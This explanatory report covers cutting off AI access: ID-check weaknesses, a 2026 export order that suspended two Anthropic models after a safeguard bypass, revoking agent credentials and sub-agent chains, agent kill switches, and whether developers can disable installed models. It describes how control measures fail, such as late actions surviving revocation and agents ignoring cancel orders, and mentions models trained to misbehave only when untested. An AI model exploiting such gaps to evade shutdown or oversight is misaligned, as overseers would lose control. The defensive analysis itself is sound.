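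The checks also exclude some legitimate users. OpenAI accepts IDs only from the countries on its list, and neither company accepts a digital ID. Someone without a passport or national identity card may have no way to qualify. Valid documents can also be rejected. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes submitting a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese for an account in English. The system reported a mismatch and locked the form, so the developer couldn't try again with a passport. This is one user's account, but according to OpenAI's instructions, its staff can't override a result.

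Criminals have more options. Qian describes AI-generated IDs and deepfakes that have passed remote checks on major platforms, and agents who travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people to complete verification in person. Some sellers offer accounts that have already passed, so the buyer never has to show a document. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* found a Chinese-language site selling TikTok accounts advertised as having cleared real-name verification.

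If a provider bans a rented identity, the penalty falls on the person who lent it. OpenAI limits each person to one verification, so someone in Kenya who took a few dollars for a selfie could be unable to verify an account of their own. The buyer can also reuse the face and documents elsewhere, for example to open a bank account for fraud, and the police would first investigate the person in the photograph.

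## What happened when the US ordered access cut by nationality?

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first government intervention to lead to the suspension of general access to a model.

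### The order and the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 was open to anyone and had strong safeguards against hacking and other dangerous uses. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was open only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day.

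The next day, a Friday, the government called Anthropic at 1 pm Eastern and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic left them running. A written order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm, and by about 10 pm users had lost access.

The order was an export control. Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model abroad or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The order therefore covered a company in Paris, a French student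 in Chicago and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, said the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Anthropic cut off access about four and a half hours after the written order. This is a poor measure of how fast it can disable a model, because its executives were also arguing with officials that day. Anthropic only had to stop Fable 5 from answering customers' requests. Nobody had to catch a disguised caller or stop a model that was acting on its own, so the case doesn't show whether a provider can detect misuse or contain a rogue model.

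### Two accounts of the reason

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He gave Anthropic no specific details of the problem.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, claimed that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). An unnamed official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered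 export controls on latest AI models*. In the same article, a source close to Anthropic replied that the first call had contained no details and that the company had never refused to fix anything. Most of these people spoke anonymously and had a side to defend, so it is hard to know what was said on the phone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in restoring access to its product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter supporting its position.

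If Anthropic was right, removing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers, because they could get the same help from another model. But the government was worried about more than the one finding. An administration official told Axios that other models didn't match Mythos. On that view, even a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards was alarming because a larger one might expose Mythos's abilities. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a general way past the safeguards, and that the reported bypass gave no access to abilities unique to Mythos.

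Anthropic also objected to the process. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen under a statute, through a transparent and fair procedure grounded in technical facts. In this case it had received only verbal evidence. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on the department's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He added that such letters don't need the formal sign-off from other departments that licence applications do, according to S&P Global (2026).

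When asked who had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre later tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is somewhat at odds with issuing an emergency order, although strong safeguards can still have a gap.

### How access came back

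The first reports of a return were false. Business Tech Navigator reported that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 on 18 June with nationality-based access controls, and advised companies to check for identity headers at their gateways. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Reports of Identity Checks and Nationality Controls on Fable 5 Are Unconfirmed* (2026) withdrew a similar story on 22 June, when Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended. (The correction contained a new mistake, since it counted green-card holders among the people the order covered.)

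The rumour was believable because Anthropic already asked some users for identification and had updated its privacy policy four days before the order. An Anthropic engineer said the identity checks were unrelated to Fable or Mythos, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*.

Mythos 5 came back first, while Fable 5 stayed off. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of named organisations "and their foreign national employees", and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list at any time. The list had more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

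Under the new rule, access at the approved organisations no longer depended on nationality. A Canadian engineer at an approved bank could use Mythos 5, while an American at an unapproved one still had no access. Anthropic could enforce this because it knew which accounts belonged to which organisations. However, the exemption as worded covered employees but not contractors, and a shared key wouldn't show which of them was using the model.

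On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, first on its own platforms and soon after on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

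Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 without checking users' nationalities. It trained a new classifier that blocks the bypass Amazon reported over 99% of the time, regardless of who sends the request, and passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The order restricted who could use the model, but the fix changed what the model would do for everyone. This suggests that nationality was a poor proxy for the risk, since an American criminal could have used the same bypass.

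### Why Anthropic couldn't cut off only foreign users

A provider can exclude people by an attribute only if it has recorded that attribute. Anthropic could see its customers' accounts and where their requests came from, but neither establishes nationality. A French student in Chicago, for example, has an American internet address.

Even knowing a user's nationality wouldn't have been quite enough to tell whether they were a "foreign person", because the export rules define that term by immigration status, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* exempt green card holders, as well as refugees and people granted asylum who meet certain conditions. A US passport would therefore show that a user wasn't a foreign person, but someone with a French passport might also have a green card.

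Anthropic's existing identity checks couldn't establish every user's nationality. Only some users had gone through them, and Anthropic accepts a driver's licence, which in most US states doesn't show citizenship. Anthropic also had no time to build a better system. It said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. To check even 100 million of them in the 90 minutes the government allowed, it would have had to process about 18,500 a second.

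Nationality was even harder to check for business customers, because an API key belongs to an organisation and doesn't identify the people using it. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose start-up that builds AI tools for lawyers, employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. TechSpot reported that the company sued the government over the order. Anthropic could have seen that Legion was an American company, but if the developers' requests passed through Legion's own server, they would have looked much like requests from anyone else at the company.

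Like OpenAI's API, Anthropic's has an optional field for a code that identifies the end user, which Anthropic may use to help detect abuse. The documentation for Anthropic's Ruby library tells developers to leave out names, email addresses and phone numbers. This is sensible for privacy, but it means Anthropic deliberately doesn't collect the information the order required.

If Anthropic had asked each business customer to promise that only Americans and permanent residents would use the models, Legion could at least have checked its own staff. The travel company from the earlier examples couldn't have made that promise, because it doesn't know the nationality of a visitor who asks whether a fare is refundable. Under a broad reading of the order, that visitor counts as a user too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) warns that services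 whose foreign customers receive a model's outputs remotely could need a licence.

The penalties also made a rough filter unattractive. If 50 million of the users were foreign and a filter caught 99% of them, 500,000 would still get through, and each could count as an unlicensed export. Anthropic lost revenue and goodwill by blocking all the Americans as well, but doing so carried no risk of prosecution. A provider in this position will probably choose the total cut-off even if it can sort its users fairly well.

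How selective the government's instructions could be in practice depended on the information each one required:

| Instruction | What Anthropic had to know | Who lost or regained access |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off one telecommunications company from Mythos, some weeks before the order | Which account was the company's | That company |
| Cut off every foreign person, 12 June | The immigration status of every user | Everyone lost both models |
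| Admit the listed organisations, 26 June | Which accounts were theirs | More than 100 institutions regained Mythos 5 |

Herrera and Nolan cite a source close to Anthropic who said the company carried out the telecommunications request quickly. The same company and government were involved on 12 June, so willingness and technical skill don't explain why Anthropic could act selectively on the telecommunications request but not on that date.

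A narrower order might have been workable. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the model weights alone would have left ordinary API users unaffected, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. It would have applied to foreign employees who can handle the weights, and an employer usually knows its staff's immigration status. But some of those employees might have been needed to fix the safeguards. Lawyers also doubt that using a model remotely is an export. Mayer Brown cites three opinions from the export control bureau, issued between 2009 and 2014, that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

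Providers could prepare for another such order by recording every user's nationality and immigration status. They would then hold a large amount of sensitive data, mainly in case a government asked for it, and the data would help only if the next order used the same attribute. If an order instead excluded people in a certain profession, or anyone employed by a particular foreign state, the provider would be unable to tell which users it covered, as Anthropic was on 12 June.

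### Software that called the models automatically

After Anthropic shut down the two models, some customers didn't know which of their programs used them. A company's software might have switched to Fable 5 automatically because it was set to use the newest model available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for calls to the models in internal tools, sales platforms, coding software and agents, and to disable or reroute those calls until they had confirmed that access was lawful.

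Searching for the names "Fable" and "Mythos" might not find every call. The firm told companies to check aliases (alternative names for a model) and fallback rules, which send a request to a second model when the first is unavailable. It also told them to ask whether outside suppliers could still be sending requests to a suspended model on their behalf.

Companies then had to do some of the sorting by nationality that Anthropic couldn't. Greenberg Traurig suggested working out which employees, contractors and affiliates were foreign nationals and whether they could reach the models, even indirectly. A foreign employee who had never opened Claude could still have used it through a coding tool that sent requests in the background. The firm also advised keeping records of when access stopped and which model replaced it. Companies were allowed to switch to Opus 4.8, but might first have to check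 their promises to customers and their own data-handling rules.

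## What happens to an agent when its credentials are revoked?

An agent that ran on Fable 5 would have lost its model on 12 June but kept its access to everything else. An agent connects a model to the systems it acts on, such as mail, databases and payments, and may hold a separate credential for each. Different organisations usually issue these credentials, so no single order revokes them all.

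An agent that loses access to its model can't work out what to do next. But its other credentials stay valid, including any it has passed to sub-agents, which are agents it starts to handle parts of a task. Those sub-agents may use a different model and keep working. A scheduled job that doesn't need a model will still run on time, and a bank will still process a transfer the agent has already submitted.

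Revoking only the agent's tool credentials leaves the model running. The agent keeps asking the model for the next step and trying it, and the tool rejects each attempt. This protects the email and money that the tools can reach, which usually matter most. But the company keeps paying for the model, and the agent can still use any tool whose credential the operator has overlooked.

According to *Agent Authenticator* (2026), agents today typically hold bearer secrets that are easy to copy and give access to far more than their task requires. The paper proposes storing a separate key for each service in hardware, so that an operator could revoke an agent's payment key without revoking its mail key.

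### A payment that outlives its permission

Suppose a cancelled flight leaves a traveller in Lisbon overnight. At 12:00 they let the travel company's agent use their mailbox and charge their card for a hotel. The agent starts two sub-agents, one for mail and one for payments, and at 12:05 each gets a token that lasts an hour. At 12:10 the payment sub-agent submits a €180 payment, which the payment service queues for 12:30. The main agent also schedules a job to check the traveller in for a new flight at 7:00 the next morning. At 12:20 a friend offers a bed, and the traveller withdraws the agent's permission.

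| What the agents had | After 12:20 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to get new tokens | Stops at once | The company's authorisation server no longer finds a grant |
| The ability to make new payments | Stops at once | The payment service asks the authorisation server about every new request |
| Access to the mailbox | Ends at 13:05 | The mail service checks only the token's signature and expiry time |
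| The queued €180 payment | Goes out at 12:30 | The payment service checked the grant at 12:10 and doesn't check it again |
| The check-in job | Runs at 7:00 | It uses the company's own service account |
| Calls to the model | Continue | They use the company's API key, which the traveller never controlled |

The traveller's screen may show at 12:20 that the agent has no access, but the mail sub-agent can still read and send the traveller's mail for another 45 minutes. This can happen even when nobody has stolen anything and every service works as designed.

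If the company had disabled its model key at 12:20 instead, the agents would have stopped at their next call to the model. The payment would still have gone out, and both tokens would have stayed valid for anyone who had a copy. Even disabling the key and revoking both tokens wouldn't have recalled the payment.

Revocation can also make the payment harder to stop. The payment sub-agent could have cancelled it at 12:19, but from 12:20 the payment service rejects all the sub-agent's requests, including requests to cancel. To stop the payment, someone at the company has to know it is in the queue and have a separate credential for clearing the queue.

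### Tokens that record who delegated what

The traveller could withdraw the agent's permission without changing their own password because the agent had its own identity. Many agents instead act under the user's login, so the services they use can't tell the agent from the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, recommends replacing this impersonation with OAuth tokens that name both the user and the agent. A service can then refuse the agent while still serving the user, and its logs show which of them acted.

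With sub-agents, the token has to record the whole chain, from the traveller to the main agent to the payment sub-agent. Each step should also narrow the permission, so that the payment sub-agent can pay for a hotel but can't open the mailbox. The main agent can request a narrower token from a central server each time it delegates. The server then has a record of every token and can revoke it, but each request adds some delay. Other token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let an agent make a narrower token without contacting the issuer. This is quicker, but the issuer may have no record of the new token.

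South calls revocation down such a chain "largely unsolved". Standards exist for an identity provider to notify other services that a user has withdrawn access, but every service has to support them. South therefore also suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows. A single-payment token wouldn't have stopped the €180 charge, but it would have prevented a second one, however late the revocation arrived.

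*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes another approach, Saurabh Deochake's Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, in which sub-agents lose their authority unless their parent agent periodically proves that it is still live. If the main agent had to give proof every five minutes, and withdrawing the grant stopped it from doing so, the mail sub-agent would lose access by about 12:25 instead of 13:05. However, a crash in the main agent would also stop the sub-agents, perhaps halfway through a legitimate booking.

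### How far should a revocation spread?

In a cascading revocation, the operator withdraws the grant at the root, and everything that depends on it loses authority. Revoking every agent below the withdrawn grant can stop unrelated work, because agents may share a sub-agent. The travel company's accounts agent might use the same payment sub-agent to pay suppliers, and those payments shouldn't stop just because one traveller changed their mind.

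A cascade can also miss agents that it should stop. If the main agent had passed part of the job to an agent at a hotel chain, the travel company's server might revoke everything in its own records but miss the hotel chain's agent.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the correct set precisely. They treat agents as points and delegations as arrows between them, all starting from trusted sources of authority. When somebody withdraws one delegation:

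**agents to revoke = agents reachable from a trusted source before the withdrawal − agents still reachable after it**

The hotel chain's agent loses its authority if its only path runs through the traveller's grant. The payment sub-agent keeps its authority because it has another path through the accounts agent. This rule works only where one surviving path is enough, so it doesn't suit a payment that needs two people's approval.

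The researchers tested the rule on recorded runs of LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had authority from more than one parent. The simple cascade wrongly revoked agents with another valid source of authority in 320 cases, and VERA preserved all of them. In much larger, computer-generated stress-test networks, one simple cascade wrongly revoked between 6 and 80 agents on average, depending on the network. Neither result measures how often companies' own agents share authority.

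VERA also identifies a problem with handling revocations one at a time. Suppose the traveller and the accounts department both withdraw their permission at 12:20. A system that processes each withdrawal separately treats the other path as still open, so it revokes nothing, even though the payment sub-agent has no valid authority left. The system has to remove both paths before it works out which agents still have authority.

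VERA doesn't deliver the revocation to the services that must enforce it. Liu and colleagues showed with their gateways that this delivery can fail unnoticed.

### Checking authority when an action takes effect

Even a perfect cascade wouldn't have stopped the €180 payment, because the payment service never rechecked the grant. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that stop controls in six widely used agent frameworks didn't reliably prevent actions already under way. A reliable stop needs a check at the last point where a service can still prevent the action.

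Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, designed a protocol around such a check. In their example, which is much like the hotel payment, a message is in a queue and a remote worker can still complete a reservation, even though the operator has received confirmation of the cancellation, revoked the original token and watched the local program exit.

The protocol gives each source of authority a version number. To withdraw the authority, the operator retires the current number, after which nobody can create or extend permissions under it. Each service that can make an action final then installs a "fence", a rule that rejects any action presented under the retired number. In the hotel example, the payment service would check the number at 12:30 and refuse to send the money.

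Zhu and Wang wanted to show that the fence stops an action even when a program ignores an order to cancel it. They started a separate program that scheduled a harmless stand-in for a payment. When the controller told it to cancel, the program acknowledged the order but presented the scheduled action anyway.

| What the controller did | Runs | What happened to the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted both times |
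| Cancelled the task and retired the authority | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancelled the task, retired the authority and installed the fence | 2 | Rejected both times |

The fence also worked after a restart, and against a program that had started before the revocation with an old copy of the records. All 17 cases in the full test suite, which also covered other faults, passed. The numbers are small because each case tests a fixed sequence of events, so the results show that the mechanism works as designed but don't measure how often late actions occur in practice. The tests ran on local software, with no bank, mail service or real payment.

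The main obstacle is that the bank has to install the fence. If the bank offers neither a fence nor a way to find out what it has already accepted, the operator can't know whether the agent's authority is exhausted. Zhu and Wang's protocol then returns "indeterminate" rather than success, even after a long silence. That result is accurate, but it doesn't help the traveller much at 12:29.

The protocol also deals with a loophole that shared agents create. Because the payment sub-agent still works for the accounts department, it could send the traveller's payment under the department's authority. The protocol lets surviving work switch to another source of authority only after a new authorisation decision for that exact operation, and it records the switch.

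*When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports late actions in software that companies use every day. One test used Kafka, a system that passes messages between programs and stores them. Santos-Grueiro paused a write request just after Kafka had authorised it, then deleted the permission and waited until every server had applied the deletion. When the request resumed, Kafka still stored the message. NATS, another messaging system, can report that no messages are stored or pending while a program is still acting on a message it has already received.

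Santos-Grueiro's remedy for Kafka blocks new uses of the permission and doesn't report the revocation as complete until earlier requests have finished. In a test deployment, this worked for one common kind of write without delaying unrelated requests. It doesn't cancel the earlier requests, so in the hotel example the €180 would still go out at 12:30, and the traveller would learn only afterwards that the agent's authority had ended. Zhu and Wang's fence would stop the payment unless the service had already committed to sending it.

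Some tools can't make such a check because they don't pass on enough information. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of an agent that merges reviewed code on GitHub, a site where developers share code. GitHub's own interface can refuse the merge if the code has changed since the review, but the tool that agents use gives them no way to request this. The agent may therefore merge unapproved code using permission given for an earlier version.

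### Suspending an agent or removing it

Revoking an agent's current tokens leaves its identity in place. The agent may still appear on access lists, and other services may still accept it, so anyone who restores or steals its login can start again. South therefore distinguishes revocation from de-provisioning, which permanently removes the identity and everything it is entitled to. The company deletes the agent from its central identity system, has every connected service do the same, and transfers or shuts down whatever the agent owned. In the hotel example, that last step should uncover the check-in job, provided the company's records link the job to the agent and not just to the service account.

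South considers removal essential for agents that work for days or weeks across many systems, such as one that sets up accounts and equipment for a new employee. But removal is a poor first response to a doubtful alert, because if the alert is false, the company has to rebuild the agent's permissions one by one. It makes more sense to suspend the agent during the investigation, then delete it if the suspicion proves correct.

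An operator can also restrict an agent without revoking its credential. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) proposes passing security warnings up and down the chain of delegation. If the mail sub-agent opened a suspicious attachment, the payment sub-agent could lose the power to make payments within that task while its credential stayed valid. The restriction could take effect before anyone had decided whether to revoke a credential.

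### Agent kill switches on sale

CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch, part of its Falcon Guardian product for monitoring agents inside a company, acts on the running program. If all three agents in the example ran on machines that CrowdStrike could control, the switch should stop them and keep them off the company's network. That would end the mail sub-agent's activity before 13:05, even though its token remained valid. It wouldn't stop the hotel payment, because the payment service already has it.

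JetStream Security, a smaller company, sells a product with the same name that works mainly on permissions. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* reports the company's claims that the switch revokes one agent's entitlements without disturbing other agents, that the operator can reverse the revocation, and that the system records every action with a timestamp. The company also says the system determines what to revoke by combining the agent's identity, the person who started the action, the employee responsible for the agent and the agent's apparent intent.

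These are the makers' own descriptions. JetStream's claim to affect only one agent depends on each agent having separate entitlements, which many companies haven't set up. JetStream's action is reversible, so it is closer to suspension than removal. In the example, it could block new payments but would need the mail service's cooperation to cut off the mailbox before the token expired. It wouldn't recall the €180 either.

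### Which agent should the operator stop?

According to Cybernews, Ariel Parnes objects to these products on the grounds that finding the right agent is harder than stopping it. Parnes adds that the operator has to find the agent in time and be able to prove afterwards what it did.

The hotel example shows why this is hard. If the payment sub-agent starts paying a stranger, it will look at fault even if it is only following an instruction from the main agent, which got it from the mail sub-agent, which read it in a fraudulent email. Stopping the payment sub-agent prevents the next payment but leaves the source of the problem running. Delegation records let someone trace the instruction back, but they have to do so while the agents are still working.

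*Optional Traps* (2026) describes a gateway that offered agents a decoy credential, which only a misbehaving agent should use, and automatically revoked any agent that used it. Each agent had its own signed identity, so the gateway could revoke one without affecting the rest. In one test, it caught three attacking agents between 39 and 59 seconds after they received the decoy. It refused all 58 of their later requests while other agents kept their access.

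In another test, the gateway revoked a legitimate agent's access. The agent had the correct key in its instructions but came across the decoy and used that instead. The trap correctly identified which agent had used the decoy, but that agent should not have been stopped. A single case doesn't give an error rate, but it supports Parnes's point that the value of precise revocation depends on the judgement behind it. An agent can also do a great deal of harm with its own valid credentials without ever touching a decoy.

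### Ending an agent's legal authority

A company can also withdraw an agent's legal authority to act for it. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) call this a "legal kill switch" and argue that it works even if the agent keeps running. Under their proposal, a public registry would link each agent to a person or company responsible for it. Before dealing with an agent, the other party's software would check whether the agent's authority was still valid. Once that software received the revocation, it would refuse to deal with the agent or any sub-agents that depended on it.

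This helps only with parties that run the checks. Suppose the mail sub-agent, whose token works until 13:05, emails a hotel at 12:40 to book a second night. It no longer has the traveller's permission, but the hotel doesn't know that. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that under common law, someone who has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound to a third party who deals with it in good faith, unaware of the revocation. They cite an English case from 1879, *Drew v Nunn*, in which a man remained liable to a trader even though his insanity had ended his agent's authority. So the traveller might have to pay for the second night.

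A contract can reduce this risk by stating that a revocation counts as notice once the registry records it, and by settling in advance who bears any loss before then. But the contract can't bind a hotel that never signed it. Blycha and colleagues say that whether a registry entry counts as notice to everyone else would depend on legislation.

Legal revocation can also be slower than technical revocation. Contracts often give one party time to fix a problem before the other may terminate, and the proposed system would delay revocation until that time had passed. The delay may suit a supplier whose agent has missed a deadline, but a company whose agent is emptying its bank account would need a contract that allows immediate revocation. The system could also narrow an agent's authority instead of ending it, where ending it would cause large losses.

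Legal revocation settles some questions that a technical cut leaves open. If the authority ended at 12:20 and the mail sub-agent stopped at 13:05, a reliable record of both times shows which messages it sent without permission. The traveller can use that record in a dispute with the travel company, even if the hotel is entitled to its money.

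## Which copies of a model can an API cut-off not reach?

Suppose the travel company moves its booking site from a hosted model to one that runs on a server in its own office. The site no longer sends travellers' questions to a provider, so no provider can refuse them, and deleting the company's old API key has no effect.

### From the developer's servers to a public download

A model's developer has the most control over copies on its own servers. It can block one account or switch off the whole model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June.

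Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to other developers' models through their clouds. The cloud company checks callers against its own customer records, so the developer may need its help to block someone. Microsoft, for example, cut Storm-2139 off from OpenAI's models. Blocking someone takes about as long as it does on the developer's own API, but the cloud company has to agree to do it.

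In a private installation, the customer runs the model on hardware it controls. Some developers license their weights for this, and anyone can install an open model. The customer decides who may call the model and can stop it within minutes by shutting down the program. The developer can usually only end the contract and, if the customer keeps running the model, go to court. Some private installations, such as the open servers that LLMjackers look for, don't check who is calling the model.

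A copy of a model on an isolated government network has no connection to the internet, so an outside company can't send it a shutdown command. The government checks its own users and controls the servers.

If somebody steals a model's weights, the developer has to find the machines running them before anyone can switch those machines off. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. About a week later, somebody posted them as a public download. Meta sent takedown notices but couldn't recall the copies people had already made, so its identity checks no longer controlled who could run the model.

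A thief still needs somewhere to run the model, and a large model requires several expensive data-centre chips. If the thief rents them, the know-your-customer checks that Egan and Heim proposed might help the cloud company notice and suspend the account, but the checks wouldn't help if the thief owned the chips.

A developer that openly publishes a model's weights gives up control of the model on purpose. A download site can remove the file and a hosting company can stop serving the model, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep running it.

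| Where the copy runs | Who checks callers | Who can stop the model | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | The developer | The developer | Minutes to hours |
| Cloud company's platform | The cloud company | The cloud company, sometimes at the developer's request | The same, plus the time it takes the two companies to agree |
| Private installation | The customer, if anyone | The customer | Minutes if the customer is willing, perhaps months if the developer has to sue |
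| Isolated government network | The government | The government | Minutes for one server, but the Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Claude from all its systems |
| Stolen weights | The thief, if anyone | The thief, or the owner of any rented hardware | Unknown, because somebody has to find the machines first |
| Published weights | Whoever runs each copy | Whoever runs each copy, and only for that copy | No limit, because nobody can recall every copy |

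Except for the Pentagon's deadline, the times are rough estimates of how long it takes to stop the model itself. Blocking a single caller can be faster in the first two settings.

### Could Anthropic switch off the Pentagon's Claude?

Two lawsuits in 2026 concerned whether a developer can reach an installed copy of its model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out most of the facts. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work, since March 2025. That autumn it told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave the company three days to drop those two as well, and it refused.

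On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that Anthropic would be designated a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. The formal decision on 3 March relied on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had also been negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The Pentagon added in a court filing that month that Anthropic might do this if it felt its "red lines" were being crossed, according to Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*.

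The Pentagon was describing a vendor-controlled kill switch for the whole model. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, told the California court that no such switch existed. He said staff couldn't log in to a military system to modify or disable a model during an operation, according to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). Anthropic told a federal appeals court in Washington the same thing in April, Miller and Swift (2026) reported in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*.

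By August the California court could treat it as undisputed that once Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the installed copy. Anthropic can't see the prompts either. On the commercial version of Claude, its safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The two restrictions that started the dispute therefore existed only in the contract. If the Pentagon had broken them, Anthropic would have had no technical way to stop it and might never have found out.

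The government's argument changed once the case was in court. On 17 March Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off. A week later he wrote only about the risk in updates. The government's lawyers later said they feared that Anthropic would supply a "poisoned" new version, and that access to the installed model wasn't the real concern.

Such sabotage would be slow and uncertain. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model rather than send a small update as with ordinary software, and the Pentagon and the cloud companies test the new model before anyone uses it. Government lawyers replied at a hearing in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them, according to Fortune (2026). A developer could indeed train a model to misbehave only in circumstances that the testers never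 think to try. But any supplier could do this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model.

Anthropic did have a slower form of power over the Pentagon, because it could refuse to supply its next model. Even a developer that can't switch off an installed model can do this, and since the installed copy doesn't improve by itself, the customer falls further behind every month. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas remarked that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

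The people who could stop Claude worked for the government. On the day of Trump's order, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, an AI service for federal agencies. The Department of Homeland Security's leaders called for firewall blocks. The Pentagon, which had the most complete control over its copies, gave its staff until early September to remove them. Hegseth wanted a "seamless transition" to another supplier, so the long deadline doesn't show the servers were hard to turn off.

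### Where the lawsuits stand

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so there are two cases, as Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) explains. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation in March and ruled on 27 August that it was unlawful. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and that nothing suggested the company would sabotage its own model. She also noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating after declaring Anthropic a threat. On 4 March, the day after the formal decision, Michael emailed the company, "I think we are very close here".

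The appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way on the second designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing necessary military work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority noted that Anthropic openly builds restrictions into Claude, and held that its motives, however noble, didn't matter under this law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

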